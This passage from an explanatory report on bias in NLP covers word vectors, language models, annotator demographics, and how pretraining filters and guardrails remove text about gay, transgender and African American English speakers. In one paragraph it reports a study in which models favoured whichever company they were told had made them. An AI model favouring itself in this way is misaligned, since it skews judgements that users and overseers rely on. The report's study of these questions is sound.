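The missing comparison is between Numberbatch with and without debiasing. Speer had made one in April, using a different task. According to ConceptNet, debiasing lowered the agreement with human judgements of how related words are by about 1%, much less than the margin of error. Debiasing may therefore have made Numberbatch slightly less accurate, but its other improvements more than made up for this. A developer who switched from GloVe to Numberbatch would still have got more accurate and less biased scores.

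The accuracy figures also provide little evidence about whether a sentiment classifier needs to score names and nationalities. The held-back words all come from the lexicon, so they are opinion words such as "unpopular", and setting every name's score to zero would not change the measured accuracy. To find out whether these scores help or hurt accuracy, Speer would have needed labelled reviews that mention names and nationalities.

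The improvement is easier to credit to debiasing for some words than for others. Speer's method specifically weakens the link between sentiment words and words for ethnicities and religions, and RNSB measures much the same link. Names are a harder test. ConceptNet's bias-checking program, *bias.py*, also keeps most of its test words separate from the stereotypes that the debiasing removes. Bias fell less for names, and the remaining differences were still larger than chance would usually produce.

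### From vectors to language models

Language models also learn associations from unlabelled text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict words from the words around them, using a corpus that may contain a large part of the public web. If articles in the corpus often mention Mexicans and illegal immigration together, learning this pattern helps the model predict the words in those articles.

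A developer can turn such a model into a sentiment analyser by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled texts. This often adds a small classifier much like Speer's, but its input is a vector that the language model computes for the whole text. Fine-tuning can correct the score of a word that occurs often enough in the labelled texts, but a word that never occurs there is likely to keep most of its associations from pretraining. This may be why the film review model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested rated "I am a [group] [noun]" sentences negative for gay and Black people, although reviewers seldom write such sentences.

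If the developer instead asks a language model for the label, the answer depends on the probabilities of the words "positive" and "negative", so one can write the score as

ln(P("positive" | prompt) / P("negative" | prompt))

This is the same kind of log-odds as in Speer's tutorial, but every association that produces it comes from pretraining, any later training and the prompt.

Researchers disagree about how much of a pretrained model's bias reaches the finished tool. Most earlier studies found little connection between a model's bias before fine-tuning and its bias afterward. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is partly because those studies used different measures at the two stages. They applied a single measure to four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. Each model had to decide which of two workers, such as a nurse and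 a carpenter, a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers recorded how much more often the model picked that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she".

Sivakumar and colleagues found that the pattern of bias across occupations in the models' basic word predictions had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the pattern in their answers to prompts. On a separate set of questions about other groups, the correlation was at least 0.69 for religion but as low as 0.47 for sexual orientation, so the study supports only a moderate connection for words like "gay". The correlations measure whether the same biases appear in both, not how large they are, and the researchers do not claim that one causes the other. They also did not test sentiment analysis.

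Before releasing a chat model, developers usually put it through instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests. Sivakumar and colleagues found that this reduced some biases but left their pattern almost unchanged. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025), which did measure sentiment, found that most models wrote more positively about groups they were prompted to describe as "we" and more negatively about those they described as "they". Its results also suggest that instruction tuning reduces some biases, since models with only pretraining were especially negative about the "they" groups, while many of the effects in instruction-tuned models were small.

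The pretraining corpus seems to matter too. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared the sentiment of sentences that various models wrote about ethnic groups. Models trained on the researchers' own dataset, HC4, wrote more neutrally, while models trained on general text mostly kept or strengthened Wikipedia's positive tone about Asian Americans. The study measured the sentiment of text the models wrote, so it only suggests how they would score text written by people.

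### When a word's vector depends on its sentence

GloVe gives "black" one vector, which mixes its uses in "a dark black alley" and "a black woman", so any negative sentiment the vector picks up from the first phrase also affects the score of the second. A language model also starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, but it then recalculates the vector in each layer using the surrounding words. In "Let's go get Mexican food", the word "food" can shift the vector for "Mexican" towards cooking and away from immigration.

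Context protects against bias best when the sentence contains enough information. Half of the sentences that Sivakumar and colleagues used were ambiguous, so the pronoun could refer to either worker, and half had only one correct answer. Given a few solved examples, the smaller Llama model had an average bias of 46% on the ambiguous sentences and 6% on the others, compared with 20% and 3% for the larger model. A sentence as short as "I'm gay" resembles the ambiguous ones, so context should protect long reviews better than short statements of identity.

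Context can also reverse an association. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added one line to a model's instructions, telling it, truthfully or falsely, which company's model it was. The models then associated good words with whichever company they had been told was theirs. A word's GloVe vector stays the same whatever text surrounds it, but a customer's instructions might change how a language model scores a group, so a test with one prompt may not predict the results with another.

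Researchers usually cannot inspect the vectors of commercial models, so they test associations with prompts. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) describes a test in which a model assigns adjectives to one of two writers, one using dialect and the other standard German. The score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean "uneducated", plus the share of the standard German writer's adjectives that mean "educated", minus one. It ranges from -1 to 1, and a model that assigns adjectives at random would score about zero.

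Newer models do not necessarily have weaker associations. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch. All seven linked its words with the names of people from migrant backgrounds, and larger, newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did so most strongly. When the prompts explicitly named the language varieties and ethnic groups, the larger models' scores approached the maximum of 1. The scores measure how strongly the models link a way of speaking to the people thought to speak it, so they do not show that the models would rate texts in Straattaal as more negative. They do suggest that greater ability makes a model better at learning such patterns.

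The associations also do not always run in the direction Google's 2017 scores suggest. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) found that all three language models it tested associated "African" with less pleasant words, but often favoured gay and lesbian identities over straight ones. The human participants showed almost no difference by sexual orientation. The models' preference could have come from changes in what people write online or from later training meant to make the models less prejudiced.

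## How the choice of annotators shapes the labels

In the Wikipedia comments, the labels were correct, and the bias came from which words appeared with which labels. Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction, depending on who supplies them. Annotators, also called raters, are themselves a sample of the people who might read the texts, and this sample can be as unrepresentative as a sample of texts.

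Developers often recruit raters on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), people who do not speak African American English (also called African American Vernacular English) are overrepresented there. Outsiders often cannot check how skewed a dataset's raters were. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half gave no information about rater demographics.

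### How a majority vote removes a minority's reading

The usual procedure is to show each text to three or five raters and keep the most common answer. Suppose 10% of raters belong to a group that reads a certain phrase as friendly, and everyone else reads it as hostile. A panel of three will call the phrase friendly only if at least two of its members come from the group. The probability of that is

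3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. With five raters it falls to 0.9%, so a larger panel makes things worse for the group. The purpose of the vote is to remove random slips, and if the 10% were slips, this would be a good result. The arithmetic is the same when the 10% are the people who understand the phrase.

A developer who checks how well the raters agree will see little wrong, because about 73% of the panels will contain nobody from the group and will answer "hostile" unanimously. Some developers also throw away texts on which raters disagree, as *Web(er) of Hate* reports for nine datasets. In this example, that would leave 729 hostile labels for every friendly one.

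### The 2019 study of African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets widely used to train classifiers. In the smaller, raters had labelled 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The larger had 99,996 tweets, and its labels included "abusive". A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to have labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

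Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same pattern. Among tweets that the raters had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. For the classifier trained on the larger collection, the corresponding figures for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The true gaps may be wider. Sap and colleagues could count a flag as a mistake only if the raters had disagreed with it, so a friendly tweet wrongly flagged by both the raters and the classifier counted as correct.

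The raters could have been right despite these figures, because the researchers assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect. They acknowledged that testing this would take a deep knowledge of each community's norms. The smaller collection also began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, and keyword searches can distort the link between words and labels.

Their experiment with raters is stronger evidence because the tweets stayed the same. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, using different raters each time. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

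| What raters considered | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the top row are statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) concludes that part of the problem comes from the annotation, not the text, which seems right. But the lower figures are not necessarily correct, because three-quarters of the raters were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that hints about an author can also reinforce raters' prejudices. Ratings from people who speak the dialect would have been a better standard.

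### What later studies confirmed and disputed

Studies have found the bias in classifiers across several datasets and tools. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube data and interviews. It found that most were still biased after it allowed for differences in grammar and meaning.

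The explanation is less settled. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, five of them in African American English. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those five, although the researchers had expected white raters to misread the dialect and Black raters not to. Only about 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

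In a second experiment with 571 posts and 173 raters, the raters' politics were more clearly related to their ratings. Conservative raters found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did, although the associations were weak. A panel that matches the population by race can therefore still be politically unrepresentative in a way that affects the labels.

Race does seem to matter for other kinds of text, but often in the opposite direction. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black raters found the same comments more offensive than every other racial group did. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that the odds of a Black rater labeling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white rater, though differences between the tweets accounted for most of the variation in the labels. Raters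 largely agree about clear cases, and their backgrounds matter most when a case is ambiguous.

Replacing the raters with language models does not avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. Eighteen of them rated texts in African American Vernacular English as more toxic than texts in standard English, and all 19 rated the dialect's writers as less educated.

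### Raters who share the identity under discussion

Another approach is to ask the people the comments are about. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study at Google and Jigsaw, used three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African Americans, and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

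On average, the pools barely differed. The odds of a control rater calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 9.6% toxic. African American raters did not differ significantly from control raters in their toxicity ratings, but they were slightly more likely to see attacks on someone's identity and slightly less likely to see insults.

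These averages hide larger disagreements about individual comments. On a four-point scale, the average ratings of the control and LGBTQ pools differed by at least one point for 12.5% of comments, and the figure for the African American pool was almost the same. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters but no control raters objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) warns against pooling ratings from different comments because such disagreements largely cancel out in an average.

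Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since two panels of five from the same pool would also sometimes differ by a point. Comments that mentioned the identities made up 71% of those with large disagreements and about 49% of those with none. This is consistent with the idea that identity matters, but such comments may also be more contentious for everybody. The study provides little evidence about dialect, because its news comments were mostly about the groups rather than conversations within them.

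Goyal and colleagues then trained one model on each pool's labels. The table gives each model's AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template test | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, real news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

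The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best on the first two tests and worst on the third, which used real comments. The lower score does not necessarily mean that the model was less accurate. The third test treated ordinary raters' labels as the correct answers, so a model that had learned LGBTQ raters' standards would lose marks wherever the two groups disagreed.

The models also differed in how well they ranked harmless comments containing identity terms below toxic comments. The LGBTQ model did better than the control model for "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The African American model did better than the control model for "Muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". Belonging to one minority evidently does not make someone a good judge of comments about another. Some of these differences could be due to chance, though, because each annotator pool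 had only one model.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) matched raters to posts more closely. Each of 6,822 posts about eight groups had three raters from the group concerned and three from outside it. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often, except for posts about Asian people, where they tended to underestimate the harm.

Suvarna and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of labels and tested each version against the group members' answers. The model got 75.2% right when trained on group members' labels, 74.9% with everyone's and 72.3% with outsiders'. The test had 669 posts, so the best two results differ by about two posts. Including group members in the panel seems to have worked nearly as well as using only their labels.

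### When members of a community disagree

All of this assumes that the members of a group share a view. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (April 2026) tested that assumption in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* using reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves with pride or affection. They collected 100 posts containing the n-word, 100 containing the b-word and 100 containing an anti-gay slur beginning with f. Six to nine people from the relevant community labelled each set.

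The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random answers. By convention, 0.80 counts as high. Averaged over the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word. Raters agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, but alpha for that question was still at most 0.33.

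Interviews with seven of the raters suggest why their labels differed. One trans person did not use the anti-gay slur because it seemed to belong to gay men. Others had grown up in countries where the words had different histories. Raters also sometimes disagreed about what a post meant. One took a post about a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another did not understand it.

The study is small, and its raters came from networks for people who work in AI, so the exact figures may not apply more widely. It had no outsiders for comparison, so it cannot show that community members agree less than other people would. Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, which may explain the value of -0.06 for whether raters would report posts containing the n-word when the author is not Black.

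The more basic difficulty is that the right answer often depends on who wrote the post, which the text may not reveal. Chance and colleagues asked each rater whether a moderation system should report the post, first if its author belonged to the group and then if not. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so Perspective in effect scored the posts as if outsiders had written them. A similar mistake may explain the high toxicity scores it gave to harmless tweets by drag queens.

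Recruiting raters from the community adds knowledge that other panels lack, but it does not produce one correct label. Estimating each author's identity might help a classifier choose between readings, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance.

### Alternatives to a single label

The cheapest alternative is to keep the share of raters who gave each answer. If 90% of raters call a phrase hostile, its label becomes 0.9 instead of 1. Many classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy

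-[q × ln(p) + (1 - q) × ln(1 - p)]

where q is the share of raters who said "hostile" and p is the model's score. This is smallest when p equals q, so the model learns to return 0.9. With majority votes from panels of three, it would learn to return about 0.97.

Recording the share of annotators who chose each label preserves the minority's reading in the data, but it may not change what happens to the comment. If the comment scores above 0.8, a website that deletes everything above that threshold will delete it either way. The shares also depend on who the annotators are. Goyal and colleagues trained their models on such shares, and the models still differed depending on which pool of annotators had supplied the labels.

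A developer could give the group's ratings more weight, just as importance weights correct a sample of texts. If half of the people who use the phrase belong to the group but only 10% of the raters do, counting each of their ratings five times and everyone else's 0.56 times brings the label to 0.5. This requires a record of who the raters were, which most datasets lack. It also lets a few people determine the result, and the developer has to decide whose reading should count and by how much.

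A more ambitious method trains a program to predict how each rater would label a text. The developer can then combine the predictions for whatever panel of raters seems appropriate. This requires many labels from each rater and several for each text. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) excluded raters with fewer than 20 labels and texts with too few raters. That left 4,638 texts from a toxicity dataset that, according to Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, contains about 106,000 comments.

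*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of these methods, cautions that a demographic group's average does not reliably predict an individual's labels, and that adding demographic information to a model may bring only limited gains. For example, a model given only each rater's community could not have predicted the disagreements over reclaimed slurs.

Collecting more ratings per comment would help, but it is expensive. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that many datasets have only three to five raters per comment, and that no grouping of the raters explains some of the disagreement in such data. They estimate that about 20 raters per comment are enough to attribute disagreement to groups fairly reliably. For a collection of 100,000 tweets, going from five raters to 20 means paying for two million ratings instead of 500,000. Recruiting raters from targeted groups also means asking them to read abuse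 about themselves. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by using Perspective to keep the share of probably toxic comments to 30%.

Developers can instead write a detailed rule and train raters to apply it. *Web(er) of Hate* argues that using a single label is appropriate for enforcing one interpretation but counterproductive for recording a range of views. A rule might be that friendly greetings are never abusive, whatever words they contain. Raters would still have to recognise a greeting in an unfamiliar dialect. Sap and colleagues point out that even some datasets with detailed definitions were biased against African American English.

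The extra expense of recruiting raters from particular groups is easiest to justify for comments about identity, where Goyal and colleagues recommend using raters from the groups discussed. It may achieve less for ordinary sentiment labels, since *Beyond Consensus* reports that raters' demographics do not consistently explain their disagreements about sentiment. A developer labelling hotel reviews might do better to spend the money on reviews that mention identities or use a dialect the raters do not speak.

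## How filters pass the error to the next model

Before training a language model, developers usually filter the text collected from the web. Some remove every page that contains a word on a blocklist of banned words. Others run a toxicity classifier over the text and drop pages that score too high. If that classifier has learned to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse, it will drop harmless pages about gay people along with abusive ones. The language model then learns from a sample skewed by the classifier's mistakes.

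A filter can pass its error to the next model even without labels. A model in pretraining learns from the text itself, so removing any kind of text changes what it learns. Importance weights cannot restore the deleted pages.

### When a filter makes a corpus more hostile

A filter can increase the proportion of hostile documents among those that name a group, but only if it removes a larger share of the benign documents than of the hostile ones. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus name a group, and 200 of them are hostile. The table compares two filters that remove the same share of benign documents but different shares of hostile ones.

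| | Before filtering | After removing 40% of benign and 50% of hostile | After removing 40% of benign and 20% of hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign documents | 800 | 480 | 480 |
| Hostile documents | 200 | 100 | 160 |
| All documents naming the group | 1,000 | 580 | 640 |
| Hostile share | 20% | 17% | 25% |

If a filter removes a share b of the benign documents and a share h of the hostile ones, it multiplies the ratio of hostile to benign documents by (1 - h)/(1 - b). The hostile share therefore rises only if b exceeds h. A blocklist of sexual words could meet this condition, because it would remove a page of health advice for gay men but keep a politely worded argument that gay men should not be teachers.

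Researchers often know what a filter removed but not b or h. They can still use an equivalent rule: the hostile share rises only if benign documents make up a larger part of the removed documents than of the original ones. One filter lowered the hostile share to 17% even though 320 of the 420 documents it removed, or 76%, were benign, because 80% of the original documents were benign. The filter that raised the hostile share to 25% removed 360 documents, of which 89% were benign.

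Both filters remove more than a third of the documents that name the group, so the model has fewer examples to learn how people use the group's name. If the rest of the corpus hardly shrinks, these documents also make up a smaller share of it.

### The C4 blocklist

The best-known example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google used to train its T5 language model. Google built it from web pages collected in April 2019 and filtered them with several rules, one of which removed any page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words, includes slurs but also the word "sex".

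In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, over three times the average for the rest. One banned word is enough to remove a document, and a long document has more chances to contain one.

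Only 31% of a sample of 100,000 removed documents belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. Of the 22 identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to be filtered out. These included "heterosexual", so the list seems to have disproportionately removed pages about sexuality in general. Several of the removed pages were about same-sex relationships, and the word "sex" in "same-sex marriage" may have been enough to remove some of them.

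The researchers also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They classed 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. The list therefore removed harmless pages, but it did not necessarily make the rest of C4 worse. By the rule above, the list raised the share of sexual or offensive pages among those mentioning "gay" only if fewer than 36% of such pages were originally harmless. That is possible, given how much pornography is on the web, but the list more likely lowered the share. Its effect on the share of hostile pages is harder to judge, because the researchers did not separate hostile pages from merely sexual ones.

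The gap between dialects was larger. Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate each document's dialect from its words. They found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English typical of Hispanic users, but 6.2% of those in English typical of white users. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

### African American English in later corpora

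Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same dialect program to 12 pretraining corpora. The dialect's share ranged from 0.007% of documents in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. It was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which the researchers included as a baseline because it keeps only highly educational pages.

The blocklist explains only part of the shortage in C4. Without it, the share would still have been only 0.11%. C4's other rules may have removed some of the missing text, since one of them kept only pages that a program rated at least 99% likely to be in English. But Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because little everyday speech in the dialect is available online.

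They also tested 16 automated filters on pages from RedPajama-v2. Only one was a toxicity classifier. Most of the others filtered for quality, often by comparing a page with text from a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove pages in African American English than pages in the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as the standard for good writing.

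The dialect program's mistakes weaken this result. Three native speakers read a sample of the C4 texts that the program had labeled as African American English, and found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of them. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The program was least reliable on the texts to which it gave the highest probability of being in the dialect. For the filter test, Deas and colleagues used pages with a probability of at least 80%, and in C4 the native speakers confirmed fewer than a third of such texts. Some of the filters may therefore have been rejecting spam, as their developers intended.

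A second test avoided this problem by using texts from known sources. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations in the dialect than song lyrics or tweets. This is mildly reassuring, but the test had no comparable texts by white speakers, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two groups' conversations equally.

The text that passes the filters may also give a model a distorted picture of the dialect. About 12% of the C4 documents identified as African American English shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. Of the documents in which the native speakers found features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with each other no more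 often than expected by chance, so that figure is unreliable.

### Which people the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on mentions of named people. They took five samples of about 103,000 web pages each and used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender and origin of the people mentioned. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

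| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
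| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

In most cases, the filters meant to remove harmful text removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, but they removed very little overall. The blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, so women's share of the remaining mentions barely changed. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed about one mention in 900, at almost the same rate for all four groups. The last two filters, which select for quality, removed far more text, and they removed mentions of men at higher rates than mentions of women.

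Some of the gap between men and women comes from pornography. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Stranisci and Hardmeier report that "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among Western women in the pages that the harm filters removed, although it was not among the most common in the unfiltered pages. A developer may well have wanted to remove the pornographic pages.

In the preprint, the Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The Reddit filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both therefore increased the flagged share of the text, by about 6% and 26% in relative terms. Because of how the harm filters work, not all the flagged sentences were hostile, but a developer who expects a quality filter to remove hostile text may end up with a larger share of it.

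This study provides little evidence about identity terms. It counted people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it would miss a page on which an unknown man mentions his husband. Perspective had a small effect on famous people's names, but its effect on sentences containing "gay" could be much larger.

Outsiders can run such tests only on filters that developers disclose. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones rarely give details about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 do not mention filtering for harm, and the report on Gemini says that Google removes harmful content based on its policies. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data, notes that some companies report filtering for safety but that none describe their methods or how much text they remove.

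### The June 2026 audit

A developer may now filter the pretraining corpus and then add a guardrail, a model that checks a chatbot's prompts and answers during use. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters and three guardrails using sentences from web pages. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from academic research. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people and sentences mentioning transgender people.

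| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 0.9 |
| HateBERT, a hate speech classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |

Four of the seven filters flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. Hatebase flagged cisgender mentions more often, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of words associated with transgender people. The other two filters showed little difference.

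These rates are so high because they come from a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, not from ordinary web text. Choosing sentences this way can create a gap by itself. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the blocklist flags 100 in each. The other filters flag another 100 sentences about the first group but only another 25 about the second. The blocklist then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group (100 of 200) and 80% of those about the second (100 of 125). The second rate is 1.6 times the first, even though the blocklist flagged the same share of all sentences about each group.

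The guardrails were not used to choose the sentences, but the same problem could affect them indirectly. All three tended to agree with the blocklist, which consists mostly of sexual words. If sexual language is more common in the flagged sentences about transgender people than in those about cisgender people, the guardrails will flag more of the sentences about transgender people.

The published figures also do not quite fit the description of the set. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates would add up to at least 100%. They add up to 101% for transgender mentions but only 77% for cisgender mentions, so at least 23% of the cisgender sentences seem not to have been flagged by any of the four. Leaving those sentences out could reduce the blocklist's ratio from 1.6 to about 1.2, and would probably narrow the guardrails' gaps too.

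Other groups had even more extreme results. Three of the systems flagged over 95% of the sentences mentioning Central America, while Hatebase flagged 0.2%. Because the three rates are so close to 100%, much of this text probably came from a few repetitive websites. If so, the rates are weak evidence of how the systems treat Central Americans in general.

Stranisci and colleagues then asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a film's most compelling characters, including a drag queen who seems to represent the activist Sylvia Rivera.

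The 88.5% is probably too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, which left fewer clear cases of abuse that several systems would flag. The students were also weighing the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, which is different from deciding whether it is toxic. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but some of their reasons are debatable. One student thought an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad was worth keeping because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but many developers would delete it as spam.

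Even if the figure were exact, the filters would make a corpus more hostile only if fewer than 88.5% of the original sentences were worth keeping, and most sentences on the web are surely harmless. The stronger complaint is that the filters delete a lot of harmless text for a modest reduction in harm. They also miss some of the text they are meant to catch. The guardrail MD-Judge classified 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters as toxic or prejudiced, although it may have misclassified some of them.

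### What the next model learns

All these studies measure what filters remove, but there is less evidence that removing it harms the next model.

Dodge and colleagues found one case where a model's associations matched its corpus. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, pairs of people from different ethnic groups and asked which of them fitted a good or bad description, such as being a bad driver. It favoured the Jewish person in 67.1% of its comparisons and the Arab person in 37.0%. This large gap led the researchers to look for a possible source in C4. In paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotional words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". They acknowledge that this does not show the corpus caused the bias.

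If the make-up of a corpus does shape a model's associations, a filter could improve those associations but make the model worse at understanding the group. The worked example suggests this would happen with a filter that lowers the hostile share but removes many mentions. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) reports such a pattern. The researchers collected 3,405 real examples of queer slang from subtitles, podcasts and the discussion site Reddit, then measured how well language models trained on different mixtures of text could predict them. They also gave the models a standard test of prejudice against queer people.

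The models that showed the least prejudice in testing tended to be worst at predicting the slang. Veloso and colleagues conclude that a model can be unbiased towards a community and still handle its language badly. A developer who ran only the prejudice test would probably have chosen one of the models that handled queer users' language worst.

The cause is less clear, because the mixtures differed in many ways besides filtering. Models trained on mixtures that included FineWeb, a collection of web pages selected for quality, generally did worse than those trained on mixtures with other web pages. This makes quality filters at least as likely a cause as toxicity filters, and it is consistent with the tests of named people, in which quality filters removed large amounts of text. The models also did worse on slang from African American and Latin American communities than on other queer slang.

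In another experiment, Veloso and colleagues gave a small language model extra training on their examples, all of which people had judged harmless, and its prejudice score improved for every queer group in the test. So a model can become less prejudiced without knowing less about a group. A filter that removes such examples may discard text that would have made the model fairer.

### Perspective API as filter and judge

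Perspective became the standard tool for measuring toxicity in research, despite its early mistakes with identity terms. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it:

| How the paper used Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline for comparing toxicity or hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
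| To measure toxicity in social science research | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

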